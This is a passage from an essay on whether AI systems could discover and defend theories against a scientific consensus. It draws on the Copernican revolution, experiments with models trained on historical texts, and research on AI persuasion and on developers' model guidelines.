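Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of an unnamed "outcome", which was really the strength of the Sun's pull, and asked it to supply the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law appears many times in the training data of all three models. The calculation is short. Within one system, the pull multiplied by the square of the distance from the Sun always gives the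 same number, and the first two values in the printed example both give about 0.0212. So the models had the right law available but did not apply it when nobody told them that the numbers were forces. The test was small and the models are now old, so stronger ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that researchers could test a machine already trained on the history of astronomy by disguising the problem.

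### Two positions or a hundred

The 2025 result left open whether transformers can't find forces or whether this one was poorly set up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton: Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers*, traced part of the problem to how Vafa's group had encoded positions. The group had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 strips and given every strip its own symbol. Nothing in the symbols showed that strip 3,000 lies next to strip 3,001, so the model had to learn the map from scratch. Liu's group found that the trained model's map was still badly blurred, and a model that can't measure distances is unlikely to find a force that depends on them.

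Liu's group replaced the symbols with ordinary coordinates. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes instead of sending planets into the Sun or off to infinity. The new model predicted accurately, but it still did not work with forces as Newton did. When it was given the previous hundred positions, the size and shape of the ellipse were easy to read from its internal numbers, and the force was harder. The force became almost perfectly readable when the model was given only the previous two positions, but the ellipse was then harder to read.

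Newton's theory explains why two positions make the difference. If nothing pulled on a planet, it would carry on in a straight line, and its last two positions would be enough to predict the next. With the Sun pulling, the prediction over a short time step Δt is:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms are simple arithmetic, so the model only has to learn the acceleration, which is the Sun's pull per unit of the planet's mass. A model with only two positions has to calculate this pull or it will predict badly. In Liu's data the Sun was equally strong in every system, so the pull depended only on the planet's position. A model with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, which is easier.

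So the machine arrived at Newton's force after people who knew Newton's theory had restricted it to exactly the information the theory requires. Liu's group acknowledge that they had to know what to look for inside the network, and that the network never produced a written law. Their paper still corrects the impression that transformers can't arrive at Newton's force.

In the same experiments, the model with the longer memory predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to errors in individual positions. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions would therefore have kept the ellipses and not needed the force. But ellipses are compatible with a resting Earth, so in this case the model that predicted better provided less evidence that the Earth moves.

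### A model that reads Ptolemy

All these systems learned from numbers. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, used texts instead, and came closer than anyone above to building Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633. He took 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older works, leaving out those on astronomy and science. He then filtered out passages that mentioned topics such as Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit, and trained a small language model with 110 million parameters on the remaining text. He further trained a copy of the model on English translations of astronomy and philosophy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's main book, Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, Plato's *Timaeus* and Sacrobosco's textbook.

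Both models then wrote 15 continuations for each of 112 unfinished sentences, such as one about planets that seem to go backwards. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the continuations.

| | Without the astronomy texts | With the astronomy texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly asserts that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Clearly favours a central or resting Earth | 3.3% | 1.9% |
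| About astronomy, but takes no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Felin and Holweg predicted that a model trained on such texts would produce confident defences of the consensus. This one's output hardly stated the consensus at all and mostly reproduced the old astronomers' caution. Phrases such as "it seems" and "according to" became much more common, and the share of passages with such a hedge rose from 11.6 to 20.2 per cent.

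The passages about a moving Earth are not discoveries either. About 94 per cent of the output was only partly coherent. One continuation that the judge labelled heliocentric attributes the seasons to Saturn retiring to the north when he is in Leo, then adds that "the whole earth moves on its axis". The surrounding text doesn't use this claim to explain anything.

De Bernardis suggests that, if his filter worked, the model produced such phrases by recombining patterns. A simpler possibility is that its training texts contained them. Ptolemy argues against a turning Earth and so has to describe one, and Aristotle reports that the Pythagoreans had the Earth circling a central fire. A filter aimed at modern ideas could easily miss these passages. The Earth's motion came up more often in the output of the model that wasn't trained on the astronomy texts, so some of the phrases may also have come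 from the general books, many of which date from long after Copernicus.

### Teaching a modern model to write like a medieval one

In the other half of his study, De Bernardis started with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters already trained on a vast collection of modern text. He trained it further on the same set of old astronomy texts, for 500 steps and for 1,000, and gave it the same unfinished sentences, five times each. This time he also had the judge record whether a passage explained things in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres and epicycles.

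| | Before | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Premodern in its explanations | 30.9% or 35.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric, among premodern passages | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern passages | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

(De Bernardis gives two different figures for how often the original model wrote in premodern terms.)

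Geocentric passages nearly doubled after the extra training, mostly because the model wrote like an old astronomer more often. About 24 per cent of its premodern passages were geocentric both before and after the training, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more inclined to argue for a resting Earth. Very few of its other passages were geocentric. If premodern passages rise from 31 to 65 per cent of the total and 24 per cent of them are still geocentric, geocentric passages rise from about 7 to 16 per cent of the total, which is close to what happened.

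The judge's definitions could have produced some of this pattern, since spheres and epicycles go naturally with a resting Earth, so De Bernardis repeated the sorting with stricter definitions. Under these, premodern passages rose from about 23 to 56 per cent, and the geocentric share among them again barely moved, from 32 to 33 per cent.

His summary, that the training changed the style of explanation but largely not the position taken within each style, holds for geocentric passages but not for heliocentric ones. Among premodern passages, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7 to 2.2 per cent, and most of the difference went to passages that took no clear position. Training on the old authorities therefore made the model less likely to contradict them, even when it was already writing in their style, but not much more likely to agree with them. This may be the study's most interesting result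 for the question of consensus.

Neither half of the study tests discovery, and De Bernardis doesn't claim that it does. The small model could barely finish a sentence, so its failure to develop a heliocentric theory is little evidence of what a better reasoner would do with the same books. Qwen had learned modern astronomy before the experiment began, so anything it wrote about a moving Earth could have come from that earlier training. Neither model had to explain observations or compare theories. They continued sentences in an old-fashioned style, so a good continuation of a sentence by Sacrobosco was one he might have written.

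### Could a model from 1911 find relativity?

Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of the same kind. Researchers would train a model on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In another version, the training data would stop before 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space, time and motion at constant speed.

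Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a series of models called Ranke-4B from scratch on dated historical texts, with 1913 as the earliest cut-off. That is rather late for this purpose, because in 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an outline of general relativity that already contained much of the mathematics. A model that had read it would start close to the answer.

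Keeping later knowledge out of the training texts is harder than choosing a cutoff year. A library catalogue may give a book's original date although the scanned copy has a modern introduction, and De Bernardis had to strip out translators' notes for this reason. Testers can search the training texts for later words and names, ask the model about later events, or check whether it predicts later texts less well than earlier ones. These checks are better at catching a stray reference to the First World War than a single paragraph of later physics, which would be enough to spoil the experiment.

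The people running the test know the answer too. If they ask the model what a man would feel in a falling lift, they give it Einstein's starting point. They can also read a thousand answers and publish the one most like relativity, but then they have done the hardest part themselves, which is recognising the right idea among the wrong ones. A fair test would fix the questions in advance and have the model choose its own best answer.

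In the 1905 version, the equivalent of Brahe is the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who by 1904 had worked out most of the equations of special relativity while keeping an ether at rest. Once completed, his theory predicts the same measurements as Einstein's. A model could therefore write down every correct formula and still defend the older framework, and testers who graded only the formulas would not notice. General relativity is a better target in this respect because a correct version has to account for the drift in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier couldn't explain.

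If a model failed, it would be hard to say why. De Bernardis's small model was trained on about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the transformer that predicted orbits for Vafa's group was trained on 20 billion. Today's largest models are trained on far more text than people wrote before 1911, so a model trained only on that earlier writing might simply reason poorly. We would learn much more from a success than from a failure, as long as nobody had helped the model.

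### New results and new frameworks

Today's strongest systems were trained on text that records how historical debates ended, so those debates can't test them fairly. They can still attempt unsolved problems, and in 2026 some of them succeeded. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that in February the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem he had been working on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about thirty attempts.

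In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found a family of arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

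This is hard to reconcile with Felin and Holweg's claim that language models can't produce new knowledge. The model even proved a famous expert wrong. But it did so within a framework that everyone accepts. Erdős would have agreed with the proof's definitions of point and distance and its standard of proof, and a mathematician who dislikes the result can check it line by line. Copernicus had no such proof to offer someone who preferred a resting Earth.

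The Erdős result does bear on the astronomers' problem in another way, because it combined known facts and methods from subjects that people had kept apart. A reasoner in 1600 could have got from the planets' periods to the law of gravity by doing the same. A system that can connect number theory with the geometry of points looks more likely to find such a route than one that only repeats its sources, though it would still need some reason to start looking.

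Jeannot considers it unproven that AI can produce a paradigm shift. He also lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI in science. That seems too generous, because language models make up reasons for wrong answers and often fail to correct their own mistakes.

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) separates results from frameworks more carefully, sorting discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. The paper lists AI predictions of protein folding and the weather as new solutions. It places Kepler's laws among the new equations, along with an AI-discovered formula for how concentrated dark matter is. For new frameworks, it lists human achievements such as calculus and field theory, and enters a question mark for AI.

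They argue that the field has been moving away from that third group. Early programs looked for explicit equations, while many of the most successful recent ones predict without giving a theory that a person could read. They say data can't cause a crisis for such a predictor, as Brahe's did for circular orbits, because it has no stated principle to contradict. Its makers can only retrain it. The orbit models support part of this. Vafa's transformer was an excellent predictor, and further success at prediction would not have shown anyone that its forces were wrong.

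The question mark dates from July 2026, and AI research moves quickly. It also covers less than it seems to, because Copernicus himself might not belong in the third group. He moved the Earth using the same geometry of circles that Ptolemy had used. Newton clearly belongs there, since he needed new mathematics for his physics. A machine could therefore do what Copernicus did, rearranging familiar parts around a different centre, without inventing any mathematics. A language model will propose as many such rearrangements as it is asked for. But none of these experiments required a machine to decide which of two such arrangements to believe when both fitted the data equally well.

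## When to break with a consensus and whether to do so in public

Suppose a machine in 1600 concluded that the Earth moves, and nearly every astronomer in Europe disagreed. Their disagreement would be evidence that it had made a mistake, and it would need to estimate how strong that evidence was before relying on its own reasoning.

The weight of a consensus depends on how good the experts' judgement is and how independently they reached it. Suppose a hundred experts each answer questions of a certain kind correctly 60 per cent of the time, without consulting one another. Each vote for a theory multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. If sixty vote for it and forty against, the majority of twenty multiplies the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. So a modest majority of mediocre judges can be very strong evidence. But if all hundred repeat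 what one equally reliable teacher told them, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Most university teachers in 1600 had learned their astronomy from the same few textbooks, so their opinions were far from independent. Brahe had worked through the question himself, but even independent thinkers can make the same mistake if they start from the same misleading observation. A hundred astronomers who trusted the apparent widths of the stars could each have worked out alone that a moving Earth required giant stars. Their agreement would have confirmed the geometry without showing that the widths were real.

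The machine would also learn less from the consensus than a layman would, because it could read the experts' arguments. If it gave weight to Brahe's argument about the stars and also to his opinion, it would largely be counting the same evidence twice. His opinion would still carry some information about things astronomers knew but never wrote down, such as how far to trust a brass quadrant in freezing weather. It could also help the machine catch its own mistakes. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes and need that check less, so it should defer less than a human would if it has good reason to think it is a superintelligence.

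### The record a dissenter needs

Most theories that experts reject are wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100 is right, and that four judges each review 10,000 rejected theories and endorse the ones they find convincing.

| Judge | True theories endorsed (of 100) | False theories endorsed (of 9,900) | Share of endorsements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses 90% of true ones, 10% of false ones | 90 | 990 | 8% |
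| Endorses 100% of true ones, 10% of false ones | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Endorses 90% of true ones, 50% of false ones | 90 | 4,950 | 2% |
| Endorses 90% of true ones, 0.1% of false ones | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The judge in the top row is wrong eleven times out of twelve when it sides against the experts, though its abilities sound impressive. Recognising every true theory would barely improve its record. A judge that likes to dissent and endorses half of the false theories does much worse. The judge in the bottom row is usually right when it dissents because it almost never endorses a false theory. This ability to reject false theories, rather than boldness, justifies breaking with a consensus.

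The starting probability that a theory is right also matters, and it varies by case. Far fewer than 1 in 100 of the theories that physics departments receive in unsolicited letters are right. A theory that a few first-rate specialists defend in print, as Kepler defended heliocentrism in 1596, should start with a higher probability.

A judge's claim to the record in the bottom row would need testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the judge endorses fewer than 1 in 1,000 false theories, testers would have to give it about 3,000 theories known to be false and see it endorse none. The judge would also have to assess them without knowing how the debates ended.

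### Continental drift and cold fusion

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and Wegener pointed out that fossils and rock formations match across the gap. He compared this to putting a torn newspaper back together and finding that the lines of print run across the tear. He reasoned that if one matching line makes the reconstruction ten times more credible, six independent ones make it a million times more so.

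Most geologists rejected drift for the next half-century. They had good reason to object, because Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Wegener also believed that surveys showed Greenland moving west by tens of metres a year, when the real figure is a centimetre or two. In the 1960s, surveys of the ocean floor found symmetrical stripes of magnetised rock on either side of undersea ridges. New floor was forming at the ridges and spreading outwards, and within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

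The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in March 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to run an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and they reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. But ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen also releases neutrons, nearly a trillion a second for each watt of heat, which could have killed anyone standing nearby. Fleischmann and Pons reported only a tiny fraction of that number, and physicists soon found faults even in that measurement. Most well-equipped laboratories that tried the experiment found nothing. A team funded by Google reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect either.

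In both of these superficially similar cases, outsiders told specialists they were wrong about their own subject, had no accepted mechanism to offer, and met with some scorn. A judge who sympathised with outsiders would have backed both, and requiring a mechanism would have ruled both out. Geologists should have known better than to require one, because they had accepted the ice ages long before anyone could explain them.

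But the evidence for continental drift differed from the evidence for cold fusion. Wegener's came from several fields and remained available for others to check. His opponents explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, although continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor. Cold fusion rested on one delicate measurement of heat, and the neutrons that were its clearest predicted by-product were missing. Copernicans also had to explain why no one had observed stellar parallax, but no known law prevented the stars from being very far away. Fusion without the neutrons would have required atomic nuclei to behave in palladium as they had never behaved anywhere else.

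A careful judge in 1930 would still have had reason to hesitate over Wegener's claim that the continents had moved. The evidence for it was good, but nobody had yet examined the ocean floor.

### Habits and institutions

In *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, Jacob Lagerros asks how someone at the time would have had to develop intellectually to accept heliocentrism. He tentatively suggests habits that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Descartes shared and that Ptolemy and Brahe lacked.

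Lagerros advises being careful about what "seems" to be the case. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein once asked his student Elizabeth Anscombe why people find it natural to think that the Sun goes round the Earth. She said it was because it looks that way, and he asked how it would have looked if the Earth were turning. It would have looked the same. Lagerros also warns against rejecting a theory because it has a strange consequence, as Brahe did over the distance of the stars. But Lagerros admits that he can't say which strange consequences people should accept, which a judge would need to know.

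His third suggestion is that scientists must sometimes trust their prior beliefs over the data. His example is Einstein's remark that God doesn't play dice, which is an awkward choice because most physicists think Einstein lost that argument. According to Lagerros, Kepler and Descartes both thought they could derive heliocentrism from first principles alone. Descartes was just as confident in constructing a physics in which whirlpools of matter carry the planets round the Sun, which Newton refuted.

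Readers of the essay objected along similar lines. One thought the Copernican movement was a plausible fad that got lucky, and compared it with mesmerism, the eighteenth-century craze for healing by "animal magnetism". The same reader pointed out that a preference for elegant theories would have counted against the germ theory of disease, which added a new cause to several that doctors already had good evidence for. Another noted that Kepler became a Copernican for religious reasons as a teenager, more than ten years before he had Brahe's data. This reader thought the part of Kepler's method worth copying was getting good data and fitting many curves to it.

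This creates a problem for learning from heroes. Lagerros picked four people because they turned out to be right, so their shared habits fill in only the table's column for true theories. To fill in the other column, he would also have to count the people who had the same habits but came to believe something false.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky instead looks at the institution that produced a consensus and asks whether the people in it would gain anything by correcting its mistakes. Ordinary investors can't expect to predict a big company's share price next week better than the market does, because thousands of skilled people get rich by spotting the market's errors. The governors of the Bank of Japan had no such incentive, and Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the bank's tight monetary policy was costing Japan a fortune. He describes three ways for institutions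 to fail: the people who decide may not be the ones who benefit, those who know may be unable to convince those who decide, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave unless others do too.

By this standard, the consensus of 1600 deserved little deference on the Earth's motion. Court astronomers earned their living from almanacs and horoscopes, and professors earned theirs by teaching the set books. Patrons couldn't tell a right answer about the Earth from a wrong one, so they couldn't pay astronomers for being right. By contrast, any laboratory that confirmed cold fusion could expect fame and possibly enormous wealth, so the many failures to confirm it were strong evidence against it.

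But anybody can tell such a story. People who sell quack cures also say doctors have no incentive to admit the truth, and an outsider usually knows less about a profession's incentives than its members do. Yudkowsky's own example is less clear than he suggests. Growth picked up after Japan's central bank changed course in 2013, which he took as support, but inflation stayed below the bank's target for most of the following decade.

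A weak institution also isn't necessarily wrong. Knowing that nobody would be rewarded for finding a mistake might raise the chance that a rejected theory is true from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The judge who endorses 90 per cent of true theories and 10 per cent of false ones would then be right in 32 per cent of dissents, up from 8 per cent, but still wrong more often than not.

Gregory Lewis defended the opposing view in an essay of the same year, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He argued that people should treat their own judgement as one among those of equally capable people, and generally go with the weight of expert opinion. This is good advice for most of us. But a superintelligence by definition has no human equals, so under the same rule the experts should defer to it, once they have some way to establish that it deserves deference.

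### Working on an improbable theory

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists judge theories in two ways, for acceptance and for pursuit. They should accept the approach that solves more of the important problems than its rivals. But they can reasonably pursue a rival that solves fewer if it has lately been making faster progress. One of his examples is Galileo's physics, which in the early seventeenth century explained far less than Aristotle's but had begun to solve problems on which Aristotle's followers were stuck.

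Laudan's distinction answers an old puzzle about how new theories get started. They nearly always begin with less evidence than the theories they replace, so if scientists worked only on theories they already believed, nobody would develop a new one far enough to make it believable.

A sensible researcher can believe one theory and work on another. Suppose a year's work on either theory A or theory B takes effort valued at 1 unit. A has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and the work would be worth 100 units if it is, so the expected gain is 5 minus 1, or 4 units. B has a 60 per cent chance of being true, but other people have already done most of what can be done with it, so the work would be worth only 2 units if B is true. The expected gain from working on B is therefore 1.2 minus 1, or 0.2 units, and the researcher should work on A while believing B.

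Yudkowsky describes a case of this kind. His wife suffered from winter depression, and the usual light boxes had not helped. He could find no study of treatment with much more light, so he filled their flat with well over a hundred bulbs, and she improved. One patient with no comparison group is weak evidence that the treatment works in general. But the experiment was worth trying even if he didn't believe it would work, because the bulbs were cheap and the possible benefit was large.

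Laudan's rule is weak in the early days of a theory, when two or three successes look like rapid progress. Cold fusion passed the test in April 1989, when several laboratories announced that they had confirmed it. Some of them withdrew their claims within weeks, and by the end of the year cold fusion failed the test. The rule's verdicts seem about right, since a claim that would have changed the world's energy supply was worth a few months of work to check.

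A superintelligence in 1600 could therefore have worked hard on the theory that the Earth moves while thinking it improbable. Others would have had little reason to object, because pursuing a theory does not involve telling them they are wrong.

### Osiander's preface and Galileo's trial

The church authorities of the time drew a similar line between using a theory and asserting it. In 1615 Cardinal Bellarmine wrote to the Copernican friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini that there was no danger in saying that one can account for the appearances better by supposing that the Earth moves, but that claiming it really moves was dangerous. He added that if someone proved it, he would have to reconsider how he read the Bible, but nobody had shown him a proof.

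Copernicus's book already carried a disclaimer of this sort. The Lutheran theologian Andreas Osiander, who supervised the last stage of printing in Nuremberg, added an unsigned preface. It told readers that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, so long as the calculations agree with observation. As an example he took the circle that carries Venus. It implies that the planet looks more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which he said the experience of every age contradicted. (The telescope later showed that Venus's width varies by even more than that.)

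Copernicus believed that the Earth moves, and he had not approved the preface. He died the year the book appeared, and his friend Tiedemann Giese complained about the preface to the Nuremberg city council. Osiander probably meant well in writing it. Two years earlier, he had suggested to Copernicus that this approach would calm the theologians and the followers of Aristotle, and the book circulated for more than seventy years before the Church acted against it. But many readers took the preface for Copernicus's own opinion until Kepler named Osiander as its author in print in 1609.

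Galileo's public statements differed even more sharply from his beliefs. Bellarmine warned him in 1616 not to hold or defend the Copernican view. Galileo framed his *Dialogue* of 1632 as an even-handed conversation, but few readers have doubted that it favors Copernicus. When the Inquisition questioned him the following year, he claimed that the book showed Copernicus's arguments to be weak. He then knelt and renounced the view that the Earth moves, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Descartes was about to publish a book that assumed the Earth moves, but he withheld it when he heard of the verdict.

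When dissent is dangerous, published agreement is a poor guide to what experts think. A count of published opinions in Catholic Europe after 1633 would have included Galileo's renunciation as support for a stationary Earth and missed Descartes altogether. A machine that learned from those texts would have to allow for suppressed dissent.

### The case for speaking out

If the machine stayed silent because everyone else seemed to agree, it would help keep up the appearance of agreement and give other doubters another reason to keep quiet. Speaking publicly also lets others correct the dissenter. Riccioli was able to find real mistakes in Galileo's physics because Galileo had published it.

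People can die when a dissenter delays publishing. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in a Vienna maternity hospital, made his colleagues wash their hands in a chlorine solution after handling corpses. The monthly death rate among mothers on his ward fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Most doctors did not accept his explanation, and Semmelweis didn't publish a full account until 1861. His delay is much harder to excuse than Copernicus's, because no lives depended on whether people believed that the Earth moves. His claim was also easy to test, since any hospital could introduce chlorine washing and see whether fewer patients died.

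### When the speaker can persuade anyone

The case for restraint is that people can be convinced without being given good reasons. Galileo was a brilliant advocate, but *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* notes that he devoted about a quarter of the *Dialogue* to his mistaken theory of the tides. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Galileo, and its listeners would be less able to follow its reasoning.

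Current AI systems are already good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more than they did.

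The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write replies as short and as slow as a human's. Normally it wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down.

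Accuracy made little difference to persuasiveness, and this is the finding that matters most for restraint. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Listeners' suspicions that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (0.05). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that, in earlier experiments, including more facts increased persuasion more than personal tailoring or a larger model did, although the evidence on tailoring is mixed.

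These results don't show that an AI could talk a profession out of its consensus. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, not specialists defending their life's work. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But specialists talk to one another for years, and a system they all consulted would talk with each of them many times.

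Listeners can work out how weak the evidence is when such a speaker convinces them. If it convinces 90 per cent of them when it is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong, being convinced should multiply a listener's odds that it is right by only 9/8. Someone who gave a theory a 1 in 100 chance beforehand should afterwards give it only a slightly higher one.

Widespread persuasion would also destroy the independence that makes a consensus informative. If ten thousand astronomers believed that the Earth moves because the same machine had told them so, their agreement would be about as much evidence as the machine's own opinion, and there might be nobody left to notice if the machine was wrong.

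None of this requires the machine to stay silent. A machine that knew about Foucault's pendulum in 1600 could have told astronomers how to hang one and how fast its plane of swing would rotate in Prague if the Earth spins. They could have checked the prediction in an evening without trusting the machine. Where such a test exists, proposing it gets most of the benefit of speaking out and avoids most of the danger. The decision is harder when the evidence is a long argument that only the machine can follow.

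### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a public document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to hold beliefs only as firmly as the evidence supports, even when that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It tells Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to be tactful without being dishonest. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a form of dishonesty.

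But Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make people's opinions more alike. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it may not mislead anyone about it. It may also write a one-sided essay on request, because both Claude and the user know that the essay doesn't state Claude's own beliefs. Osiander's preface would fail this standard, since readers couldn't tell that the disclaimer wasn't Copernicus's.

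Under these rules, an AI model in 1600 that put the probability that the Earth moves at two-thirds should give that estimate if asked, and add that nearly all astronomers disagreed. It shouldn't raise the subject in unrelated conversations.

OpenAI approaches the matter mainly through objectivity. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model's factual stance shouldn't change with the mood of a conversation. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not choose one based on what it thinks they want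 to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

This protects users from flattery, but it helps less when, in the model's judgement, the better evidence is against the experts. An objective answer could then mean a fair report of either expert opinion or the evidence. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) described the aim on contested political and cultural subjects as helping people explore several perspectives instead of offering a single answer. A model that treated astronomy the same way would explain Brahe and Copernicus equally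 well and leave the choice to the reader.

Anthropic's rule gives a model more freedom to contradict the experts, both when they are wrong and when it is. If the model resembles the judge who endorses one false theory in ten, it will usually be wrong when it contradicts official bodies, and it will state its errors to a very large audience. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as these documents intend. Even a model that followed Anthropic's rule perfectly would need to know how often it accepts false theories to tell a good reason for disagreeing with the experts from one that only looks good.
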